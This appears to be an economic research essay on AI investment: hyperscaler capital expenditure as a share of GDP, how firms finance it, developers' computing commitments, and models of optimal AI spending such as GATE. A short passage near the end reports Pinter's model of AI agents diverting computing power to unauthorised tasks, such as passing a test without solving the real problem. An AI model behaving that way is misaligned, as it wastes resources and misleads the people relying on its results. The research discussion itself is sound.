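Alphabet can raise large sums repeatedly because it already has a profitable business. In the third quarter its operations generated $42.3 billion, and it raised another $41.1 billion by issuing notes and selling shares. The total, before repaying older debt, was 1.02% of American GDP for that quarter. So a single firm briefly had about the share of output that the commenter guessed, though it spent only $51.4 billion of the money on capital projects, across many uses.

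If the illustrative firm in the worked comparison raised another 0.5% of GDP from investors and put all of it into the project, its funding share would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%, without any growth in sales. A firm's size is therefore a less rigid limit than it appears in the table. But investors would have to expect a good return, and other companies are also asking them for money. In its filing, Meta's committee said that fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had already made raising capital harder. It also noted that borrowing on this scale can damage a company's credit rating.

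### What can a state do that a firm cannot?

A government can tax people who don't want what the money pays for. If Alphabet raised the price of advertising by 12% to pay for AI, some advertisers would go elsewhere. If a government raised income tax by the same proportion, it would lose some revenue to avoidance, but most people would pay.

This power has limits, especially for governments that people can leave easily. Zuckerberg told Meta's committee that he was considering moving out of California because of a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. An American could not avoid federal taxes in the same way by leaving the United States, because the federal government taxes its citizens wherever they live.

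The power to tax is also why lenders trust a state with far more debt than a firm. The federal government's publicly held debt is nearly six times its yearly revenue. Alphabet would have to borrow about $3 trillion to reach that ratio at its current revenue. Its lenders would want to know which future product would repay them, while a government can promise to repay its lenders out of taxes on everything its citizens produce.

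A state can also obtain things without paying the market price. In a war it can conscript people and require factories to fill its orders first. A firm that wants another company's chips or engineers has to offer enough to persuade the company to sell or the engineers to move. Comparing shares of GDP therefore understates what a state could achieve if it were willing to use compulsion.

A failed project would harm a firm much more than a government. Suppose a project cost $1 trillion, all of it borrowed at 4.6%, and produced nothing. The interest would be $46 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the federal government's revenue, and the government could refinance the debt indefinitely. For Alphabet, the interest would be 27% of a year's operating cash flow at the 2026 rate, and the company would have to pay more than 4.6% once lenders saw the loss. Alphabet would probably survive if its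 advertising business stayed healthy. A company with no other profitable business would go bankrupt, and might do so well before the project failed if lenders lost confidence in it.

Politicians can lose office over a failure that the state easily survives, so a government may be more cautious than its finances require.

Bankruptcy limits how much a firm can borrow, but it can also make a firm willing to risk more. Shareholders lose at most what they put in, and most of them own shares in many other companies. If the possible profit were large enough, a pension fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic could accept a plan with a high chance of ruining the company. Citizens can't spread their risk across countries. They depend on one state for their pensions, health care and defence, so they have good reason to object if it stakes 40% of its resources on a single project.

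## How much do firms now spend on AI, and how do they pay for it?

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, more than any other company and equal to 0.67% of American GDP. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan about $730 billion, or 2.2% of GDP. Analysts call these four companies hyperscalers because they run computing on a very large scale. They often include the software company Oracle in the group.

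| Company | Capital expenditure, latest quarter | Share of that quarter's US GDP | Planned for 2026 | Share of 2026 US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | 0.94% | $220 billion | 0.67% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 0.63% | $195–205 billion | 0.60–0.63% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 0.55% | $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 0.43% | $135–145 billion | 0.41–0.44% |
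| These four | $208.8 billion | 2.6% | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% |
| Oracle | $28.5 billion | 0.35% | $90–95 billion | 0.28–0.29% |

Oracle's quarter ended in August, and its plan is for the year to May 2027. All of these figures cover whole companies, not single AI projects. Amazon's plan, for example, also includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, or 0.42% of that year's GDP.

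None of the four has published a spending figure for 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 (*Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*, 2026). Meta is still working on its budget but expects to keep investing aggressively. Alphabet is expected to spend $300 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), though it won't provide details until its next results. If American GDP grows by 5% in current dollars, $300 billion would be 0.88% of GDP in 2027.

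### Why do published totals differ?

Estimates of large technology companies' spending in 2026 range from about $600 billion to over $800 billion. The lowest is from the Swiss bank UBS, which expects major technology companies' AI-related capital expenditure to exceed $600 billion, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) puts the four largest companies' total investment, including non-AI investment, at more than $700 billion. Adding Oracle's current plan brings the total to about $820 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.

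Goldman Sachs must be using a similar total. Its strategists expect hyperscalers' spending to grow by 54% in 2027 and by 12% in 2028, reaching $1.4 trillion that year, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. These figures imply about $1.25 trillion for 2027 and $810 billion for 2026.

India's ICICI Bank Research expects the five companies to spend $729 billion in 2026, NDTV Profit reports. That is less than the total of the companies' own plans, perhaps because the forecast was made before Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July.

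Leases and customers' payments cause smaller differences. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes equipment on long leases, while its cash spending was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Meta instead counts lease payments when it makes them. Oracle expects at most $70 billion of its $90–95 billion to be net cash spending, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*. If a smaller cloud company buys chips and leases them to a hyperscaler, a total that includes both companies may count those chips twice.

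The research firm Gartner publishes much larger numbers because it counts the whole world's spending on AI, including what customers pay. Business Standard gives Gartner's forecasts:

| World spending on AI | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | $1,563 billion | $2,397 billion |
| of which AI servers | $528 billion | $957 billion |
| Services | $576 billion | $746 billion |
| Software | $458 billion | $649 billion |
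| Cybersecurity | $51 billion | $86 billion |
| Generative AI models | $28 billion | $51 billion |
| Total, including smaller items | $2,750 billion | $4,050 billion |

Gartner's 2026 total equals 2.1% of world output, but it counts some spending twice, so it isn't the share of output that funds AI. When a bank pays for an AI service, for example, part of the money goes towards servers, which Gartner also counts under infrastructure. Some of the expected growth comes from higher memory chip prices.

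### How fast has the share grown?

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts hyperscalers' capital expenditure at 0.3% of American GDP in 2019, 0.6% in 2023 and 1.4% in 2025. Analysts' forecasts imply 3.1% in 2027 and about 3% a year until 2029, according to Asianet Newsable. Slok's 2025 share equals about $430 billion, more than the $380 billion that Wachter and Wachter give for five companies.

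According to Slok's figures, the share is rising by 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 points in the fastest phase of the American housing boom and 0.15 points in the telecoms boom.

The forecasts all show another large rise in 2027, but they differ on later years. ICICI expects $1.07 trillion in 2027 and $1.21 trillion in 2030. If GDP grows by 5% a year, both amounts would be about 3.1% of it, so the share would stop rising after 2027. Goldman's forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2028 would be 3.9% of that year's GDP.

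### Money from the existing business

Operating cash flow is the easiest money for a company to use because it doesn't require persuading a lender or promising interest. Shareholders bear the cost, since they could otherwise have received the cash as dividends or share buybacks.

This money is now running out. ICICI calculates that capital expenditure took a little over a third of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow from 2018 to 2021 and 45% from 2022 to 2025. It forecasts 90% for 2026 and 104% for 2027. The latest accounts show how uneven the position is:

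| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure ÷ operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | 125% |
| Oracle | June to August 2026 | $23 billion | 123% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | 121% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | 106% |
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | $58 billion | 68% |

Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026), and its ratio is calculated from that shortfall. A year earlier, it had $14.8 billion left over. Microsoft's ratio uses cash spending only. The company had $18.6 billion left after that spending (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*) and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*).

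Oracle's ratio makes its finances look stronger than they are. Oracle (2026) reports operating cash flow of $23 billion on revenue of only $19.3 billion, presumably because customers paid in advance. Those prepayments covered $11.4 billion of its capital expenditure, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Oracle still has to supply the computing that these customers have already paid for.

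ICICI's ratios imply that the five companies' operating cash flow will grow from about $810 billion in 2026 to $1,030 billion in 2027. That would be about $40 billion less than the capital expenditure ICICI forecasts for 2027, and $220 billion less than Goldman forecasts. Even if ICICI's forecasts are right, the companies would need to raise more than $40 billion, because Microsoft's spare cash doesn't pay for Amazon's data centres, and they must also pay dividends and repay old debts.

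### Bonds

Companies fill most of the gap by borrowing. The hyperscalers had borrowed $220 billion in 2026 when ICICI published its report. ICICI estimates AI-related borrowing by all companies at $489–570 billion for the year.

Companies pay more to borrow than the government, which now pays about 5% on ten-year bonds. At an illustrative rate of 6%, interest on $220 billion of debt would be $13 billion a year, or less than 2% of the five companies' operating cash flow. Hyperscalers as a group can therefore afford the interest for now, but repaying the debt will be harder if the investments fail.

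About 80% of the hyperscalers' bonds mature in more than five years, which protects them from having to refinance everything at a bad moment. But much of the equipment they buy will wear out or become obsolete before the bonds mature. Three quarters of Microsoft's latest capital expenditure went to short-lived equipment such as processors, up from two thirds in the previous nine months, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. A company that buys such equipment with a 20-year bond will still be paying interest on the bond long after it has replaced the equipment.

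Firms lose access to bond money gradually, as lenders demand higher interest and rating agencies downgrade them. This has gone furthest at Oracle, which owes $125 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*. That is about 1.4 times the revenue it expects this fiscal year. S&P Global downgraded Oracle's credit rating in July because of weak cash flow and rising business risk. UBS also reports weaker demand for large technology companies' bonds. But Microsoft says it hasn't yet used the debt markets for its AI spending.

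### Private credit and leases

Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than from banks or buyers of publicly traded bonds. Meta used private credit to finance Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture in which it owns 20% and funds run by Blue Owl Capital own 80%. The venture borrowed about $27 billion to build the data centre, which Meta rents.

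The joint venture's debt cost about 6.6% a year, roughly a percentage point more than Meta paid on its own bonds at the time. In exchange, the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, and Meta can leave the building after a few years. Meta still bears some risk because it guaranteed part of the building's value if it leaves early. Lenders will stop making such loans if they doubt that the tenant will stay or that anyone else would want the building.

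A lease has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The owner borrows to buy the chips, and the company renting them pays over several years. The rent has to cover the owner's interest and profit, so leasing usually costs a hyperscaler more than borrowing directly. Leasing also depends on the owner raising money and building on time. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because rented computing capacity was late, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. Microsoft expects the delayed capacity to raise its spending in the first half of 2027.

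### New shares and money from suppliers

Selling new shares dilutes existing owners, but the money doesn't have to be repaid, which makes it suitable for investments that may fail. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion this way in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, and it raised another $12.4 billion in the third quarter. Oracle raised $20 billion from share sales from June to August.

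This source of funding is the most sensitive to investors' mood. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its third-quarter results, their worst daily fall ever. A company with other money can wait for a better price, but one that needs cash immediately has to accept whatever investors offer.

Suppliers sometimes invest in their own customers. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of an AI developer's shares, and the developer might then spend the $10 billion renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company gets its cash back as revenue, but it has used up chips and electricity, so in effect it has exchanged computing for shares. The developer gives up part of its ownership and often commits to using that supplier.

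Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of income from outside its normal operations, mainly because its stake in Anthropic had risen in value. That income made up most of Amazon's pre-tax profit, but Amazon didn't receive it in cash.

Investments by suppliers don't add to the money available to the industry as a whole, unless the supplier raised it elsewhere. They can also make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier's own money pays for some of its sales. These investments end when the supplier needs its cash for its own buildings, and Amazon and Alphabet are already spending more than their businesses generate.

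### A developer without an older business

Anthropic can't fund its computing from advertising or shopping, so its accounts show more directly what AI earns. In its filing of 2 November 2026, it reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and more than in the whole first half of the year. But quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million was only 3% of revenue, so customers paid for almost all of that quarter's running costs. Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

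The commitments of about $895 billion equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Whether Anthropic can pay the $70 billion due within 12 months out of revenue depends on how quickly it grows:

| Growth per quarter | Revenue over the next four quarters | Left after $70 billion of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | −$2 billion |
| 10% | $87 billion | $17 billion |
| 47% | $195 billion | $125 billion |

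Anthropic would still have to cover staff and other costs from what is left. But it should get through the year without difficulty, because its cash at the end of September and the money it raised in November total about $237 billion.

The later years will be harder to pay for. If the other $825 billion were spread evenly over six years, it would come to about $138 billion a year, twice Anthropic's current annual revenue and 0.42% of American GDP in 2026. According to the filing, the company has little room to reduce some of these payments. Herrera reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on computing from Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave at short notice.

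OpenAI has made even larger commitments. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion for computing by 2030, or around $120 billion a year. It has signed more contracts since then, including a new one with Amazon's cloud business in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's yearly target fell by almost a third within a few months, so its headline commitments are a poor forecast of its spending.

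### Why is a commitment not yet spending?

A commitment is a promise to pay in later years, so it can't be compared directly with one year's GDP. Alphabet's commitments of $1.08 trillion equal 3.3% of American GDP in 2026, but the company would need more than five years to spend that much at its 2026 rate of capital expenditure.

Some promised money will never be spent. Many announcements describe plans that either side can still drop. Others depend on a supplier finishing a data centre, and the customer may owe nothing if the data centre isn't finished. Even a binding contract doesn't guarantee payment. If a developer ran out of money, its suppliers would have to renegotiate or find other customers.

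Oracle's customers have contracted to pay it $664 billion in future, and Microsoft's business customers have contracted to pay it $677 billion. Part of that money will pay for data centres that already appear in the two companies' capital expenditure, so adding customers' commitments, such as OpenAI's, to the hyperscalers' spending would count some of the same computing twice.

Oracle expects $332 billion, about half of its contracted revenue, to arrive within 36 months. That averages $111 billion a year, compared with the $90 billion it expects from its entire business this fiscal year. Oracle will earn this money only if it builds the data centres on time and its customers can pay, which OpenAI might not be able to do if its investors lost confidence.

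### Is revenue catching up?

Revenue from cloud computing is growing very quickly, though more slowly than investment. Goldman estimates that hyperscalers' capital expenditure will roughly double in 2026.

| Business | Revenue, latest quarter | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
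| Oracle cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 121% |
| All four | $117.3 billion | 59% |

Growth at Amazon and Microsoft is also accelerating, from 37% and 43% respectively in the previous quarter. These businesses are profitable, and Google Cloud's operating profit tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, Asianet Newsable reports. Microsoft says customers still want more computing than it can supply.

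Old chips also seem to be holding their value. According to 龙, Oracle's customers renewed or replaced every AI chip contract that expired last quarter at prices 20% higher than before, and most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence against the fear that chips become worthless after two or three years, but the prices also reflect the current shortage and could fall quickly once the companies have installed another $1 trillion of equipment.

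If the five companies spent $1 trillion a year, cloud revenue would have to grow by more than 10% a year to cover depreciation after five years. Suppose three quarters of the spending went to equipment that lasts five years and the rest to buildings that last 20. After five years, depreciation would be about $810 billion a year. The four cloud businesses currently have revenue of $469 billion a year, at the latest quarterly rate. Growth of 20% a year would raise that to $1.17 trillion after five years, leaving $360 billion after depreciation for electricity, staff and profit. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to only $755 billion, which is less than depreciation alone.

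This calculation is rough, because Meta earns its return mostly from advertising and much of the cloud revenue comes from services unrelated to AI. It still suggests that the investment would not be a disaster if growth fell by more than half and then stayed near 20%. Goldman's strategists reach a figure of similar scale by looking at customer spending. They estimate that people and companies would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for hyperscalers to earn strong returns.

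Jassy forecasts that Amazon's cloud revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and thinks it could reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Reaching that level in five years would require growth of 40% a year, compared with 18% over ten years. Jassy has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but he can also see Amazon's signed contracts and customer orders.

Forecasters have underestimated demand before. Gartner forecasts worldwide spending on generative AI models of $28 billion in 2026, but Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. Gartner's figure may exclude some of what Anthropic sells, but the comparison suggests that such forecasts are a weak reason to expect a slowdown.

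The case for a plateau in spending rests mainly on financing. UBS thinks spending growth could peak in 2027 because the spending is straining the companies' cash flows. Investors expect those cash flows to turn positive again in 2028 if AI services earn enough. ICICI also expects borrowing to peak in 2027, and revenue to pay for more of the investment after that. On this view, spending stays above $1 trillion a year but stops growing much faster than the economy.

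Growth is also slowing in the businesses that fund AI spending. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Some investors fear that people are asking AI systems questions they used to type into the search engine. Amazon's advertising growth fell from 26% to 12% in one quarter, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blames part of the fall on the changed date of a large sale. If AI takes revenue from search and advertising, it reduces the main source of money for building more AI.

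Slok sees a risk of a bust but does not forecast one. A boom that adds 0.85 points of GDP a year could shrink at a similar pace if demand disappoints. Spending would take two years to fall from 3.1% of GDP back to its 2025 share. Housing investment fell in a similar way, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008.

Some of the demand for computing is also less secure than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the cloud companies' largest customers, get part of their money from investors. New business orders at Microsoft fell by 12% in the latest quarter, though mostly because a very large order had raised the figure a year earlier. UBS finds little clear evidence that AI has increased productivity across the economy, and customers will eventually need to see such gains to keep paying more.

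Anthropic's near break-even quarter is the best evidence that investors aren't paying for most of this demand. If its revenue had depended on selling computing far below cost, its operating loss would have been much larger. One quarter at one company can't settle the question, and OpenAI may be in a worse position. Spending of around 3% of GDP in 2027 still looks likely, because the companies have already signed many of the contracts and most can still borrow. Spending at that level in 2029 would depend on revenue they have not yet earned.

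## How much would it be rational to invest in transformative AI?

A company should be willing to spend as much on transformative AI as it expects to earn from it. In 2020 Cotra suggested calculating this amount instead of assuming that spending stops at 1% of GDP. The calculation needs estimates of the surplus that transformative AI would create for the world, the share of that surplus one firm could keep, and the size of the leading firm by then. Cotra described the method but didn't estimate these quantities.

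### What one firm should pay

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**Most a firm should pay = chance of success × share it keeps × yearly value of the work AI does ÷ discount rate**

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's labour income at about $50 trillion a year. Suppose AI could do all of this work and one firm kept 1% of its value, or $500 billion a year, as profit. If that profit lasted forever, it would be worth $5 trillion to investors who want a yearly return of 10% (their discount rate). If an attempt to build such AI had a 20% chance of earning this profit, the attempt would be worth $1 trillion.

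That $1 trillion would pay for a whole project and equals 3.1% of American GDP in 2026. Spread over five years, it would be $200 billion a year, or 0.61% of 2026 GDP. That annual amount is about what Alphabet plans to spend on all its equipment and buildings in 2026.

The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Illustrative case | Alternative | Most the firm should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the firm keeps | 1% | 0.1% | $100 billion |
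| | | 5% | $5,000 billion |
| Chance of success | 20% | 2% | $100 billion |
| | | 50% | $2,500 billion |
| Discount rate | 10% | 20% | $500 billion |
| | | 5% | $2,000 billion |
| Part of all work that AI can do | 100% | 30% | $300 billion |
| How long the profit lasts | Forever | 5 years | $379 billion |
| When the profit starts | Next year | 10 years later | $386 billion |

The share of the gains the investor keeps and the chance of success matter most, because nobody can estimate either to within a factor of ten. Timing matters too, since the attempt would be worth $146 billion if the profit started ten years later and lasted only five years.

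Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that the leading models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make sense if AI raised productivity enough. At a 10% discount rate, a $300 billion investment has to earn $30 billion a year to break even if its advantage over competitors lasts forever, $79 billion a year if it lasts five years, and $173 billion a year if it lasts two. A short-lived advantage is quite likely if competitors can copy or overtake the model.

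Estimates of AI's value to the economy also differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares forecasts that range from modest productivity gains to explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses three scenarios instead of a single forecast. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

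The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. That is at most $650 billion a year at the 2026 level of GDP. If the whole AI industry kept half of that gain forever, the income would be worth about $3.3 trillion, or four years of capital expenditure by the five largest companies at the 2026 rate. The gains would be far larger under Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If world output grew by 32% a year instead of 3%, it would be about $37 trillion higher in the first year and $87 trillion higher in the second.

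The formula works badly for growth that fast. If the firm's profit grows, the formula subtracts its growth rate from the discount rate. Growth of 5% a year would double the answer to $2 trillion, but growth of 32% would make the value infinite. In reality, interest rates would also rise, and no firm could count on keeping the same share of such an economy forever.

The formula also gives the most a firm should pay to have any chance at all, which can be more than the best amount to spend. Suppose that $300 billion buys an 18% chance of success and $1 trillion buys a 20% chance. The extra $700 billion adds two percentage points, which are worth only $100 billion, so the firm should stop at $300 billion.

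### Would firms follow the calculation?

Firms could spend more than this out of charity or curiosity, as the commenter on Cotra's draft suggested, or less because of the limits on raising capital that Cotra stressed.

Even slight altruism could matter in the illustrative case, because the firm keeps only 1% of the value. If the other 99% were a real gain to other people, and the owners valued a dollar for others as much as one cent for themselves, they would be willing to pay almost twice as much. Curiosity is harder to quantify, and it doesn't depend on the size of the surplus.

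Limits on capital probably matter more for a project costing $1 trillion, since very few owners could pay for one out of charity. The firm would have to persuade investors to accept an 80% chance of losing everything. It would also struggle to prove that its chance of success was 20% rather than 2% without revealing its methods to competitors. Investors who thought the chance was 2% would provide at most $100 billion.

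Firms can also have a selfish reason to spend more than the formula implies. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from its existing business and has a 20% chance of losing all of it to a competitor's AI. At a 10% discount rate, eliminating that risk is worth $200 billion, even if the company's own AI never brings in new profit.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole world. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as given. It works as follows:

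1. The world spends part of its output on chips, chip factories and data centres, and another part on research into better chips and algorithms. The research increases how much computation each dollar buys.
2. Some of the computing power goes into training. Larger training runs increase the fraction of tasks that AI can do.
3. The rest runs "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside people.
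4. More work gets done, so output rises, and the world can invest part of the increase in more computing power.

Tasks that AI can't do yet hold back the economy in this model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), treats tasks as complements, meaning that a lot of one task can't fully make up for too little of another. Potlogea and Ho give the default strength of this effect as −0.65 (zero would be weaker, and more negative numbers are stronger). If AI does a fraction *f* of tasks, digital workers are unlimited, and all people move to the remaining tasks, the paper's equations imply:

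**Effective labour, compared with no automation = (1 − f)^(−2.54)**

Effective labour is then 2.5 times as large when AI can do 30% of tasks, 5.8 times at 50% and about 345 times at 90%. Large investments can therefore pay off long before AI can do everything. In Potlogea and Ho's simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated.

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other capital to maximise a typical household's well-being over time. Epoch AI left out competing firms to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. GATE therefore estimates what the world as a whole should spend if it receives all the benefits and the planner knows that enough computation will eventually automate every task.

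With the model's default settings, the best amount to invest in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output in the model (21% of the IMF's larger figure for that year). This is the total for AI hardware and research worldwide. It is so high because labour income is about $50 trillion a year, so spending $25 trillion could roughly pay for itself if it made full automation arrive more than about six months sooner.

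Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable assumptions. In one version, the planner sees only a tenth of the effect of research spending, to imitate developers who can't keep most of the benefit. This hardly changed investment in 2025, probably because it doesn't affect the return on buying chips. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes reduced investment to around 15% of world output, which is still about 47 times the share that the five largest American technology companies spent in 2025.

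Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly why real spending is so much lower. They suggest several reasons:

- AI firms may keep only a small fraction of the benefits, although their test suggests that this isn't the full explanation.
- Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily.
- Nobody knows how much it will cost to automate physical work with robots.
- Investors may dislike risks they can't quantify, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy each other.
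- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, but add that one should weigh this against AI's possible harms. Epoch AI called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic when it released the model, and advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) criticise GATE in several ways that affect its investment figure. GATE assumes a single planner who never duplicates work, whereas competing developers train similar models separately. Benzell would divide the training computation by five to allow for this, although the change might delay progress by only a year because computation grows so quickly. Benzell and Fradkin also point out that GATE leaves out the need to replace much of the world's existing equipment with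 robots to automate physical work.

Benzell objects mainly to the planner's saving decisions. Automation would move a huge amount of income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different fraction of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. Benzell would let users choose the saving rate. Both economists also object to assuming that every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus, is equally substitutable.

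The robot problem seems the most damaging to the 24% figure, because much of the $50 trillion pays for work that computing power alone cannot do. The default growth of 23% in 2027 is also doubtful, since Benzell and Fradkin gave growth that fast a chance of about one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. GATE is useful for showing that a small chance of full automation could justify very large spending, but not for predicting what share firms or governments would choose.

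### How spending responds in other models

In Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), spending depends on when governments and company leaders "wake up" to the possibility that AI could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. After that, the supply of chips limits investment more than willingness to pay does.

Davidson guesses that world spending on AI computation would then grow by about 25% a year, up to a ceiling of 10% of world output. Hardware research could take another 3%. If world output grew by 5% a year, spending on computation would take over 13 years to rise from 1% of output to 10%. GATE's planner, by contrast, invests close to the optimal amount from the start.

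Davidson's ceiling is based on wages. About 60% of GDP goes to workers, and if AI did their mental work, people might pay a similar share to rent chips. Davidson reduced this to 10% because running AI has other costs and AI might be much cheaper than people. The largest training run can use up to a tenth of the world's computation, so it could cost about 1% of world output. That was $1.28 trillion in 2026, four times Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Davidson justifies the higher limit by arguing that AI would be earning trillions before anyone attempted such a run.

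*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) takes a more gradual approach, adding AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In the model, AI investment speeds up technological progress and automates work, but it also increases carbon emissions. Growth in output per person reaches 2.1% a year if AI resembles earlier information technology and 4.1% if it resembles the industrial revolution, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI.

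The best investment rate by 2100 is 3.3% of world output for the weaker AI and 5.1% for the stronger one. If governments limit warming to 2°C, these rise to 3.7% and 12.7%. Climate policy makes AI a better investment because warming would otherwise damage the economy that generates the returns on AI. Without stronger policy, climate costs offset about a fifth of the economic gains from the weaker AI and a quarter of those from the stronger one.

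| Model | Spending included | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | World AI hardware and research | 24% in 2025 |
| GATE, smaller research benefits and uncertainty | World AI hardware and research | About 15% in 2025 |
| Davidson | World AI computation | Ceiling of 10% |
| Davidson | World hardware research | Ceiling of 3% |
| DICE-AI, like information technology | World AI investment | 3.3–3.7% by 2100 |
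| DICE-AI, like the industrial revolution | World AI investment | 5.1–12.7% by 2100 |

Much of the difference comes from how valuable AI is in each model. The stronger AI in DICE-AI raises growth to 4.1%, far below the 32% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The lower shares are therefore not evidence against large investment in AI that meets that definition. All of these shares are for the world's total AI spending. By comparison, the five largest companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is about 0.64% of world output.

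### Private and social returns

A firm considers only its own profits, while a government should also consider what everyone else gains or loses. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for it, and competitors can learn from a firm's research without sharing the cost. These benefits are a reason for society to invest more than firms would choose to.

But some private gains are not gains for society. If AI takes over $50 trillion of work and the people who used to do it produce nothing else, output doesn't rise. Income moves from workers to AI companies and their customers. Society gains only if AI does more work than people did, or if those people do something else useful. Protecting an old business from a competitor is also worth much more to the firm than to society.

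Competition can push total spending too high. Suppose five firms each have a 20% chance of winning a market worth $5 trillion. Each would be willing to spend up to $1 trillion, so together they could spend the market's entire value. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this waste, but Fradkin guesses that firms' inability to keep the benefits of their research matters more, which would leave total investment too low.

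Risk is another reason for society to invest less. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. The more computing power agents divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each firm knows about the danger but ignores its own tiny effect on it.

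For example, suppose the disaster would destroy half of a year's world output, and extra AI capacity raises its probability from 2% to 3%. This increases the expected loss by $640 billion at 2026 output, but a firm that owned 1% of the extra capacity would bear only a very small part of the loss it caused. Under Pinter's conditions, people would be better off if all firms reduced their capacity slightly.

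This result doesn't hold for every economy. In Pinter's example with two industries, the market invests too little in one of them, because expanding it makes the other industry's product more valuable and gives agents there a reason to do more useful work. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible inputs, and their central answers implied that agents would divert relatively little. These answers are weak evidence, but Pinter's model shows why a profitable investment can still be too large for society.

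The acceptable level of risk also depends on how much people value additional wealth. Jones (2025) considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. If a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, people should accept a 33% risk. If the value of additional consumption falls faster than this as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, people might accept a 25% risk even then, because AI would reduce their risk of dying from other causes.

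### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if we place no value on future generations.

American agencies typically value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5–10% of their income each year to remove it.

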